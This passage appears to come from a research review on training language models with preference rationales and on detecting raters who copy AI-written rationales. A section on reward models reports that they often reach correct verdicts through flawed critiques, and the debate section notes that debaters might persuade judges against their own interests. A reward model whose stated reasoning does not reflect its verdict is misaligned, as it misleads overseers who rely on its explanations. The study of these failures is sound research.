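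A rater comparing two responses can see both, so the models have no private text to quote from. But the rater may still lack evidence needed to check the responses, like a judge who hasn't read the story. The rater may not have looked up the date of the Pisa tower, may be unable to run the code in a response, or may not have time to read a report that a response summarises. Opposing advisers with access to the evidence seem most likely to help in these cases. They are much less useful when the rater has read two short emails and is deciding which is friendlier.

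### What carries over to preferences

The results on evidence should also apply to the factual parts of a preference. A rater who sees the encyclopaedia's date without a verdict can check Response A and still judge independently how much the error matters. Evidence of this kind doesn't help with that judgment.

When raters judge tone or clarity, their only evidence is the responses themselves. A team could highlight relevant passages without saying which response is better, but the choice of passages can easily suggest a verdict. If the model highlights one rude phrase in Response A and nothing in Response B, the rater can tell that B is the model's choice. In the pilot by Bansal and colleagues described earlier, people relied less on an AI when it was wrong if they also saw highlights supporting the opposite answer, which suggests that highlighting passages from both responses would be safer.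 None of the experiments in this section tested this on preference judgments.

Having raters judge before they read a rationale is the easiest design to transfer to preference data, because a person can have a preference even when there is no correct answer. But if a rater chooses the friendlier email, reads a rationale and switches to the other one, the rationale may have pointed out something the rater cares about, or it may have persuaded the rater to abandon a good preference. On a factual question, the team could use an answer key to distinguish the two, but here it knows only that the rater switched. The effects of practice are also hard to transfer, because people can get better at checking dates, but it isn't obvious what improvement would mean for preferences.

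The debate results are the least certain to transfer. Judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment had to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct, and they usually began with no opinion. The researchers say that debate might work differently on political or ethical questions, or with judges who already hold strong views. They also consider questions where the right answer depends on the user's situation and values. Debaters would then need to know about the user or ask, and they might persuade the judge to see the question in a way that leads to an answer against the judge's own interests.

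Sometimes the model can see information that shows which reply is better, but the rater can't. In the example about music and hormones, the rater couldn't see the earlier messages, which might have explained why one reply mentioned a movie. Two models that had read the whole conversation could each defend a different reply by quoting from it, as the debaters did with the story. That might work well for a conversation too long for anyone to read. For a short one, the team could show the rater the missing messages.

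## Do preference data with rationales train better models?

Labelling teams pay for rationales in the hope of training better models. Just et al. tested whether rationales help when nobody has checked them. They trained some models on preference pairs alone and others on the same kind of pairs with model-written rationales added, then compared the models' answers.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

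The method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO appeared in May 2023. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 6* that many groups were then struggling to get open versions of the older pipeline working.

In the older pipeline, a model earns a score for each response and pays a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Write x for the prompt, y for a response and π(y | x) for the probability that the model writes y in reply to x. Let π_ref be the same probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. Training looks for the π with the highest average value of

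score(x, y) − β × log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where β sets the price of drifting. The best π is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( score(x, y) / β ) / C(x)

where C(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for that prompt sum to one. Solving for the score gives

score(x, y) = β × log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β × log C(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so C(x) cancels. The model's own probabilities can therefore replace the reward model's scores. Let y_w be the chosen response, y_l the rejected one, and θ the parameters that training adjusts. Write g(y) for log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), which is how far training has raised the log probability of y. The DPO loss for one pair is

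−log σ( β × [g(y_w) − g(y_l)] )

Before training, g is zero for both Pisa answers, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers Response B is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises g to 4 for Response B and lowers it to −6 for Response A. With β at 0.1, the chance becomes σ(1), or 73%, and the loss falls to 0.31.

### Adding the rationale to the loss

Just and colleagues start from the label-first split described earlier, which multiplies the probability of the label by the probability of the rationale r given that label. The negative logarithm of a product is a sum, so the loss has one term for the label and one for the rationale. The label term is the DPO loss. For the rationale term, they use the probability that the model being trained would write r if asked why y_w is better than y_l. The full loss is

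−log σ( β × [g(y_w) − g(y_l)] ) − γ × log π_θ(r | x, y_w preferred to y_l)

The split itself gives γ = 1. Any other value is a choice about how much weight to give the rationale, and the main experiments use 2.

For the Pisa pair, the model's input is the question, both answers, and the information that Response B is better. The second term falls as the model becomes more likely to write that Response A gets the tower's date wrong. Users never see this explanation, so training on it can improve the model's answers only because both terms adjust the same parameters.

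The rationale also supplies much more training text than the label. If the model gives each token of a 50-token rationale a probability of one half, the second term of the loss is about 35 before weighting, while the label's term is 0.69 at the start of training. The exact weight seems to matter little. Varying γ from 1 to 10 changed the results against plain DPO by at most seven percentage points for any one model and type of rationale.

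### What the models learned

Just and colleagues trained on up to 12,000 pairs from each of two public datasets, Orca and UltraFeedback. In the main experiments, they used Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, which wrote its own rationales. They fine-tuned a copy of it on the chosen responses before starting DPO from that copy. GPT-4o then compared the models' answers to 512 test prompts.

On Orca, the model trained with plain DPO levelled off at a win rate of about 60% against the starting model after 9,000 pairs. With rationales, the model reached that rate after 3,000 pairs and later passed 66%. In direct comparisons on both datasets, the model trained with rationales eventually beat the one trained without them more than 60% of the time. Rationales also helped with ORPO, a different training method, where the version with rationales won 55% of comparisons and lost 43%.

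The judge, GPT-4o, had instructions to choose the more "helpful, harmless, and concise" answer, which complicates these results. On Orca, the model trained with plain DPO gave answers that were on average more than five times as long as those of the model trained with rationales. Many of the rationales praised conciseness, so the second model may have won partly because it learned to be concise. A rationale writer with no access to the original raters can easily add a preference of its own in this way.

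Length probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Just and colleagues found that models trained with rationales also beat plain DPO on the length-corrected win rate in the AlpacaEval 2.0 test. The evidence for greater accuracy is weaker. On a set of trivia questions, rationales raised the share of exact answers from 34.9% to 35.7% after training on Orca, and from 31.5% to 33.1% after training on UltraFeedback.

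These figures come from the 2024 version of the paper, which Just and colleagues later revised as *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment*. In the revised abstract, they still report faster learning and sometimes a better final model, but no longer claim that rationales reduce verbosity or hallucination.

### Does it matter whether the rationales are right?

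To test irrelevant rationales, Just and colleagues shuffled them between pairs, so the reason for preferring one history answer might be attached to a question about cooking. The model trained on shuffled rationales won less than 1% of comparisons with the model trained on the originals. A model trained on rationales with their meaning reversed won 10% and lost 87%.

A win rate below 1% suggests that shuffling badly damaged the model and didn't just remove useful reasons. Both tests compare bad rationales with the originals, so they don't show how much of the original gain over plain DPO came from correct reasons about particular pairs. They also use extreme errors, while a real dataset is more likely to contain a minority of plausible but false rationales. The experiments didn't vary how many rationales were false.

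The original rationales contained errors too. For a question about which organs secrete hormones, the paper prints two rationales for preferring an answer about the kidneys. According to one, the rejected answer goes into excessive detail. According to the other, it mentions only that the kidneys secrete hormones, without specifying which ones. At least one of these must be false, and a rater could tell which by reading the rejected answer. The model evidently learned something useful from data with mistakes like this. It might have learned more if someone had removed them, but the experiment can't show that.

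The two kidney rationales come from separate sets that Just and colleagues created, one by asking for general reasons and the other by asking for detailed ones. General reasons led to faster learning. With Zephyr, another small model, training with general reasons beat plain DPO in 55% to 58% of comparisons, while training with detailed ones won 48% to 51%, which is no clear improvement. The researchers suggest that general reasons repeat common qualities, such as clarity and directness, that a model can easily apply to new prompts.

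The model learned more quickly from the vaguer claims here, which is awkward for validation because the detailed claims are the ones a rater can check against a sentence or a source. The preference for conciseness could explain some of the difference, since GPT-4o also rewarded conciseness.

### Where the theorem stops

Just and colleagues support the experiments with a theorem about the generalisation gap, the difference between a predictor's average loss on its training pairs and on new ones. For a predictor that sees the rationale, they give the limit

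gap ≤ √( (2c² / n) × [I(θ; z) + δ + η] )

and for one that sees only the prompt and responses,

gap ≤ √( (2c² / n) × [I(θ; z) + I(θ; s | z)] )

Here n is the number of training pairs and c measures how widely the loss can vary. I(θ; z) is how much information the trained parameters retain about the labels. I(θ; s | z) is how much they also retain about the particular prompts and responses, much of which may be irrelevant. The theorem assumes that a predictor with access to the rationale retains at most a small amount, δ, of that extra information. It also assumes that H(r | z), the uncertainty about the rationale given only the label, is at most η.

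Suppose I(θ; z) is 10, I(θ; s | z) is 90, and δ and η together are 15. The square brackets then contain 25 with rationales and 100 without, so the limit on the gap is half as large with rationales. A learner without rationales would need four times as many pairs to reach the same limit.

The advantage depends on η being small, which means that someone who knows only that Response B won could nearly guess the rationale. That is plausible if every rationale calls the winner clearer, but not for a rationale about a tower's completion date. If a writer were equally likely to give any of 1,000 reasons, H(r | z) would be about 10 bits, and specific rationales for thousands of different prompts would vary much more than that. The theorem therefore does not cover the most informative rationales.

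The way η scales is also a problem. Just and colleagues define the label and rationale for a single pair, but the inequality used in the proof applies to information in the whole training set. Across n independent pairs, the rationales could carry up to n × η of information. Dividing by n leaves η, so on this reading that part of the limit does not shrink as a team collects more data.

η also doesn't explain the damage from shuffling, although the paper presents shuffled rationales as a case of large η. Shuffling leaves the collection of rationales unchanged, and a two-way label can remove at most one bit of uncertainty about a rationale, so breaking the link between them can raise H(r | z) by at most one bit. If shuffling makes the limit much worse, there must be another cause. Perhaps δ rises because the predictor has to go back to the details of the prompts and responses.

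More fundamentally, the theorem analyses a predictor that receives the rationale and outputs the label, but the loss trains a model to output the rationale given the label. That model must later answer users with neither. Even for the task it covers, the theorem only compares two upper limits on the gap, and a smaller upper limit doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem that rationales can help.

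### Reward models with unchecked critiques

Critiques can also be used to improve the reward model rather than the final model directly, for example by giving the reward model a critique to read along with each response. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) compares critiques from several language models. With a small reward model, critiques from GPT-4 Turbo improved accuracy in every category tested. Critiques from a much weaker chat model helped in some categories and hurt in others.

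A reward model can also write its own critique before it judges a response. *Sailing by the Stars*, a 2025 survey, describes critiques that end in a score or a choice and may also suggest how to improve the response. The "critique-out-loud" reward model of Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) is an early example.

Developers now often train such models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for picking the response that the label marks as better. This can reward a bad critique that comes before a lucky choice, since a guess has an even chance of being right. Suppose a model has a sound reason for its choice on 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest. It will be right on 80% of pairs, and a quarter of its correct choices will be lucky guesses.

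*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models reach the right verdict with a flawed critique. It used pairs from HelpSteer3, whose annotators had written reasons for their rankings, and counted a critique as flawed if its main arguments overlapped too little with the annotators' reasons. The critique was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a small reward model's. On mathematics problems, by contrast, models almost never reached a right answer through invalid reasoning.

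In one example, two answers explain the causes of the French Revolution. The reward model correctly prefers the first, but its critique describes both as factually correct and praises the first for its structure. The human annotator had preferred the first answer because the second contained historical errors. If the reward were based only on the verdict, that critique would count as a success.

A sound critique could also make a different point from the annotator's, so the share counted as flawed may be somewhat too high. The researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 45 of them correctly when it compared their main arguments with the human text, and 36 when it judged them without that text. The sample is small, but it suggests that a person's written reasons can help detect errors that a capable model misses by itself.

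### Training with human-written critiques

Wang and colleagues turned this comparison into a reward. A reward model receives 1 for the right verdict, plus a bonus if its critique is similar enough to the human one. It receives nothing for a wrong verdict, however similar the critique. For pairs without a human critique, a second model predicts the bonus and keeps learning during training.

A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained without the bonus averaged 61.6% across seven benchmarks. The paper reports 64.8% for the version trained with the bonus, but the seven listed scores average 63.4%, so the improvement is 1.9 points instead of 3.2. The effect on models trained with these rewards looks larger. A model trained with the critique-based reward won 52.3% of comparisons against one trained with the verdict-only reward and lost 39.4%, averaged over four judge models whose results varied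 a lot. The winning model also wrote shorter answers.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, extract more detail from the human text. Their system trains a helper model to list the points that a good critique of a particular pair should cover. It then marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's critique. If m points match, u are missing and e are incorrect, the critique's score is

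2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that matches three points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6 / (6 + 1 + 2), or 0.67. A mistake lowers the score more than an omission does. As in Wang and colleagues' method, the score adds to the reward only when the verdict is right. If every attempt at a pair fails, the reward model tries again with the list of points but without the correct verdict.

Li and colleagues trained on 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 had human critiques from HelpSteer3. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks for two base models.

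| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating the human critiques (12,000 pairs) | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on labels only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Labels and similarity to human critiques (Wang and colleagues' method) | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| Labels and EnGRICH's lists of points | 69.2% | 70.3% |

EnGRICH gains about three points over labels alone. In the same test, the earlier method from Wang and colleagues makes almost no difference. Li and colleagues ran that method themselves as a baseline for their own, so it may have underperformed. Still, the result suggests that human-written reasons don't reliably help unless the training method uses them well.

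The benefit also seems to depend on extending the human critiques to pairs that have none. When Li and colleagues scored critiques only on the 12,000 pairs with human text, Gemma's average was 67.4%, the same as with labels alone. When they froze the helper model after its initial training on human critiques, the average fell to 66.7%. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that giving the bonus only on pairs with human critiques, and rewarding the verdict alone on the others, worked worse than using no bonus. A team that can validate rationales for only part of its data may therefore get no benefit.

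Li and colleagues also varied the number of human critiques from none to 12,000 while keeping all 60,000 pairs and labels the same. Benchmark accuracy and critique quality both improved as the number rose. This is close to the experiment a buyer of rationales would want, but adding human critiques also added supervision from Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger model. Qwen turned each critique into a list of points and produced further training labels for the helper. Separating the two effects would require having Qwen write the same number of lists without seeing the human critiques.

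The gains carried over to models trained against these rewards. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the final model scored 21.4% with EnGRICH's reward and 19.2% with the labels-only reward. On a test of following precise instructions, the scores were 87.1% and 83.7%. EnGRICH still produced some unreliable critiques. With Gemma as the base model, they accompanied 17.1% of its correct verdicts, compared with 25.8% when the researchers removed the critique score from the reward.

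### The missing comparison

AI-written rationales that people have validated fall between the unchecked model-written text that Just and colleagues trained on and the human-written text that Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues used. The latter two studies used a model to compare each new critique with the human-written text. None of the three trained on both validated and unvalidated rationales for the same pairs. CriticGPT was trained on people's ratings of model-written critiques, but its task was to find bugs, and the experiment didn't measure whether validated rationales improve a model trained on preferences.

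To isolate the effect of validation, a team could have a model write one rationale for each pair, have raters accept or reject it, and then train otherwise identical models on different versions of the data:

| Training data | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| Labels only | The starting point |
| Labels and every rationale | The effect of unchecked text |
| Labels and the rationales that raters accepted | The effect of validation |
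| Labels and the same number of rationales, kept at random | The effect of having fewer rationales |
| Labels and the same number of rationales, chosen by another model | Whether the check needs a person |

The labels should stay the same throughout, even if a rater changes their preference after reading a rationale. Otherwise an improvement could come from better labels rather than from the rationales. If raters reject a rationale, the team should remove only the rationale and keep the pair. Raters may reject rationales more often on difficult pairs, so dropping those pairs could make the data easier as well as cleaner.

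People who haven't seen the rationales should judge the final models' answers. The test prompts should include cases where the longer or more confident answer is wrong, because otherwise a rationale that only praises style could pass for a good one.

An experiment testing whether human validation of rationales improves the trained model would need to be larger than the existing ones. Reversing every rationale cut the win rate against the original model from an expected 50% to about 10%. If harm rises in proportion to the share of false rationales, which is only a guess, one false rationale in ten would lower the win rate by about 4 points. Raters who caught half of the false rationales would recover about 2 points. A test with 512 prompts has a good chance of detecting a difference of about 6 points from an even split, but detecting a 2-point difference would take roughly 4,900 prompts.

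The team would also want to know whether it could have spent the money better. At the invented times from the earlier Pisa example, validating 10,000 rationales takes 4.8 minutes each, or 800 hours in total. In that time, the same raters could fully compare another 4,000 pairs, and a model could write unchecked rationales for all of them at little cost. To justify the spending, the validated dataset would have to train a better model than both this larger dataset and the original dataset without validation.

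## How can a labelling team tell whether raters are checking or copying?

Five raters who accept every rationale a model writes without reading the responses will have a 100% acceptance rate, agree with each other on every pair, and be exactly as accurate as the model. If the model is right 90% of the time and careful people working alone are right 75% of the time, the copiers will look better than the careful raters on all three measures.

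Agreement is especially easy to misread because teams often treat it as a sign of quality. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), five crowdworkers labelled each quotation from conversations about COVID-19 with themes, such as people's reasons for getting vaccinated. When they worked without seeing GPT-4's labels, only 8% of those labels were applied by all five. When the interface highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance, 38% were.

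GPT-4 also appeared to become more accurate, although its labels had not changed. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly added labels, was 0.47 when the answer key was the majority vote of unassisted people and 0.79 when the key came from people who had read its suggestions. One theme, "basing decisions on data", went from 4 quotations to 19. A rise in agreement can't show whether people noticed themes they had missed or just copied.

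Questions that test whether workers understand the task don't settle this either. Workers in the same study failed 11.6% of these questions, and the rate didn't change significantly when they had assistance. The questions used quotations on which nearly everyone agreed, so a worker could pass them and still copy the suggestions on harder quotations.

### Setting up the test

To measure copying, a team has to know what raters would have chosen without the rationale. A test could go as follows:

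1. Decide which response in each pair is better before anyone involved sees a rationale.
2. Have the model write a rationale for each pair, and note where it favours the worse response. Replace some of the other rationales with known-wrong ones.
3. Randomly assign raters to three groups. One group sees only the responses, another also sees the rationale from the start, and a third chooses a response before seeing the rationale and can then change its answer.
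4. Give all three groups the same pairs over the same period, with the same number of raters per pair.
5. Record each rater's preference, their view of the rationale and the time they spent.
6. Compare the groups' accuracy separately on pairs where the rationale favours the better response and pairs where it favours the worse one.

The correction rate is raters' accuracy on the second kind of pair. Raters who check should become more accurate on the first kind without losing much accuracy on the second.

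Random assignment matters because people differ in how readily they trust a model. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, though the researchers had prepared them by hand. People who had been more negative about AI in an earlier survey caught more of the wrong figures but also rejected more correct ones. If one group had more AI enthusiasts, the team could wrongly blame the interface for that group's mistakes.

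Accepting and rejecting should also take about the same effort. Beck and colleagues had half their participants type the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, and this group rejected fewer. A form that asks raters to explain only their rejections probably encourages them to accept.

### Planting known-wrong rationales

The team can plant rationales that fail in different ways. For the Pisa pair, where Response B is better, they might look like this:

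| Rationale shown | Careful rater's view of the reason | Careful rater's preference |
|---|---|---|
| B is better because A gives the wrong year for the start of work | False | B |
| A is better because B gives the wrong completion date | False | B |
| A is better because it is more concise | True, but outweighed | B |
| B is better because A gives the wrong completion date | True | B |

A rater who copies agrees with all four reasons and chooses whichever response the rationale favours. If the rationale wrongly criticises A's starting year, that rater still records the right preference, so only the separate question about the reason reveals the copying. The last row includes a correct rationale to identify raters who reject everything.

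People catch some kinds of planted errors far more often than others. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study caught 82% of figures with mistakes such as confused digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke the task's rules for a valid answer. The same people would catch 72% of the errors in a test that was four-fifths digit mistakes and one-fifth rule violations, but 41% if the proportions were reversed. A test made up mostly of wrong dates could therefore greatly overstate how carefully raters check rationales that exaggerate a trivial difference.

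In *EduPanel*, 12 experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that some of the ratings were planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the ratings that were about right. A labelling team needs both figures, because an expert who disagreed with 44% of all ratings at random would catch about as many errors without checking anything.

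Planting usable errors is also difficult. *EduPanel* altered 34 ratings but discarded eight because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video.

The experts usually kept their own scores when they disagreed with a rating. They revised 21% of their scores after seeing a planted wrong rating and 17% after seeing one that was about right. They had already scored every video without the AI, so keeping a score was often the correct response to a planted error. A labelling team should therefore check the final preference as well as whether raters objected to the rationale. It should also remove the planted rationales before training a model on the data.

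### What first judgements, time and written reasons can show

If raters record a judgement before reading the rationale, the team can see which answers change afterwards. Suppose the rationale favours the worse response in 100 judgements, and raters initially choose the better response in 40 of them. After reading the rationale, they switch away from the better response in 15 of those 40 and switch to it in 5 of the other 60. The final correction rate is 30%, and the first judgements let the team see that this reflects 15 correct answers lost and 5 gained.

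Some people would change their minds on a second look even without a rationale, so the unassisted group should also get a chance to revise its answers. *EduPanel* had no group that rated the videos again without the AI, and it acknowledges that practice could explain some of the experts' improvement. Asking for a first judgement can also reduce copying, as in the meal experiment described earlier, so if raters normally see the rationale from the start, the team also needs a group that does.

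Time is a weaker clue. In Beck and colleagues' study, participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on correct ones, and their average time was the same whether they judged an item correctly or not. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, people took 66 to 79 seconds per quotation with GPT-4's suggestions and 54 seconds without them, even though their labels moved much closer to GPT-4's. Part of the extra time may have gone on an added question about how helpful the suggestions were. Very short times can still be useful evidence, since a rater who approves a date in three seconds almost certainly hasn't looked it up.

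Asking raters to explain their choices is not a very reliable test. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then justify the choice. On a fifth of the trials, the justification page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and the justifications they wrote were similar in length and writing time to those for their real choices.

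In one case, a participant chose an answer explaining how the planet Venus became associated with Lucifer. After the swap, they praised the other answer for its "specific and accurate information", although that answer said Lucifer was a planet. The page didn't show the two responses side by side, which made the swap harder to spot, and some people's justifications still matched their original choice. But if a rater can write a plausible defence of a choice they never made, they could presumably also write one for a rationale they never checked.

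### Choosing a reference when no answer is right

A planted false date is clearly wrong, but a correction rate for preferences requires some way of deciding which response is better. One option is to use the choice of the person who asked the question, as in Shi and colleagues' pairs of chatbot replies. This suits a developer who wants to please that user, provided the raters see everything the user saw, which they didn't in that experiment.

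An expert panel is another option, but the experts have to judge before they see the model's output. The main reference scores in *EduPanel* came from a researcher who had read the AI's comments. Against these scores, the experts' average error on a five-point scale fell by 0.14 points after they saw the AI's ratings. The drop was smaller, 0.05 to 0.10 points, against references built only from the experts' blind ratings. If the person who sets the reference has also read the model's reasons, part of the apparent improvement may come from the model's influence on both that person and the experts.

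The team should also keep a record of how the experts' votes split, because if seven prefer Response B and five prefer Response A, a rater who chooses A hasn't clearly made a mistake. The team could count errors only on pairs where, say, at least ten of the twelve experts agree, although the result would then apply only to fairly clear preferences.

A team can compare raters' choices with their own earlier ones. Raters first judge a set of pairs without rationales, then judge the same pairs again some weeks later, half of them with rationales. If they repeat their earlier choice on 80% of pairs without a rationale but on only 60% when the rationale argues against that choice, the rationale is probably changing their choices. The 80% also shows how much consistency the team can reasonably expect.

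Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer preference questions without holding a genuine opinion, so some inconsistent answers may not reflect a real preference. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from their data reversed the majority judgement about harm for 18.6% of prompts. Because filtering alone could change the result, a team that plans to filter its raters should set the rule in advance and apply it equally to every group.

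A team can also measure how much rationales influence raters without deciding which response is better. It randomly assigns each rater to read a rationale for Response A or one for Response B. Suppose 75% choose B after reading the rationale for B, and 40% choose B after reading the rationale for A. The difference of 35 points is the rationales' effect. An effect that large could be reasonable if the rationales give good reasons, so the team repeats the comparison with rationales that contain false claims. If the difference is still about 35 points, raters are probably not checking the claims.

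### How many items the test needs

Suppose a team wants to detect a fall in the correction rate as large as the one Shi and colleagues found with candidate answers and rationales, from 36.7% to 20.6%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size (80% power), and a 5% chance of a false positive if there is no difference. The usual approximation for the number of model-wrong items in each condition is

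n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two correction rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power. The calculation is

7.84 × (0.232 + 0.164) / 0.0259 ≈ 120

Each condition therefore needs about 120 items that the model gets wrong. If the model errs on 34.7% of items, as Sonnet did, the team needs about 350 items in total (120 / 0.347). Shi and colleagues' rates are for committees of three, so a test like theirs would need about 1,050 judgements in each condition. To detect a fall half as large, the team would need about 530 items that the model gets wrong, or roughly 1,500 items in total.

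The formula assumes that results are independent across items and between the two conditions. Using the same items in both conditions breaks the second assumption, but this usually helps. Items that are hard for one group tend to be hard for the other, so a paired analysis can often detect the same fall with fewer items.

Results from the same rater are also related, and this makes the test less precise. If each rater judges m of the model-wrong items and the correlation between a rater's results is ρ, the required number grows by a factor of roughly

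1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 21 such items per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 2, so the team needs about 240 model-wrong items, or 690 items in total. Beck and colleagues used a factor of 1.25, estimated from earlier work on the same kind of table. With that factor, the team would need 150 model-wrong items, or about 430 in total.

Planting errors can reduce the total number of items needed. If half of all rationales argue for the worse response, 240 items provide 120 useful ones. Seeing so many errors might make raters unusually suspicious, though Beck and colleagues found no clear sign of this in short sessions. People who saw three wrong figures at the start performed about as well on the next seven as people who saw three correct ones. The team should report results for planted and natural errors separately, since one kind may be easier to catch.

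### Two data faults that changed a comparison

Even a test with enough items can give the wrong answer if the groups' data differ for some other reason. Shi and colleagues found two such problems in their study and corrected both.

The researchers collected some answers before they built their rating platform. These answers had no label for the type of assistance, so the software counted them as unassisted. On the FACTS Search questions, unassisted panels ended up averaging 7.26 responses per question, compared with about 3.15 for assisted panels. Larger panels usually vote more accurately. If individual raters choose correctly between two options 60% of the time and make independent mistakes, a panel of three is right 65% of the time and a panel of seven 71%. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, combining an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence raised unassisted accuracy from 75.1%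 to 80.6%.

The extra votes made unassisted raters look better than they were, and Shi and colleagues report that this reversed the apparent effect of assistance. They removed all the answers they had collected before the platform existed.

The other fault made unassisted raters look worse. CulturalBench, a set of questions about different cultures, asks for four true-or-false judgements per item. The program that read the answers accepted "1: TRUE" but silently discarded variants such as "1. TRUE". It dropped 25.8% of the answers from unassisted raters, who typed them freely, but only 0.08% in the subtask condition, where the interface controlled the format.

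The unassisted panels therefore had only about 2.2 usable answers per item on average, against a target of three. This fault accounted for most of the apparent advantage of subtasks on CulturalBench. A more flexible program recovered 1,376 of the 11,043 ratings. In another 286 responses, raters had listed only the statements they thought were true, and the researchers counted the remaining statements as false.

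A team can catch both faults by counting the usable answers per item in each condition before it looks at accuracy. If some panels are larger, the team can draw the same number of answers at random from each. Giving every group the same answer buttons would prevent the formatting problem.
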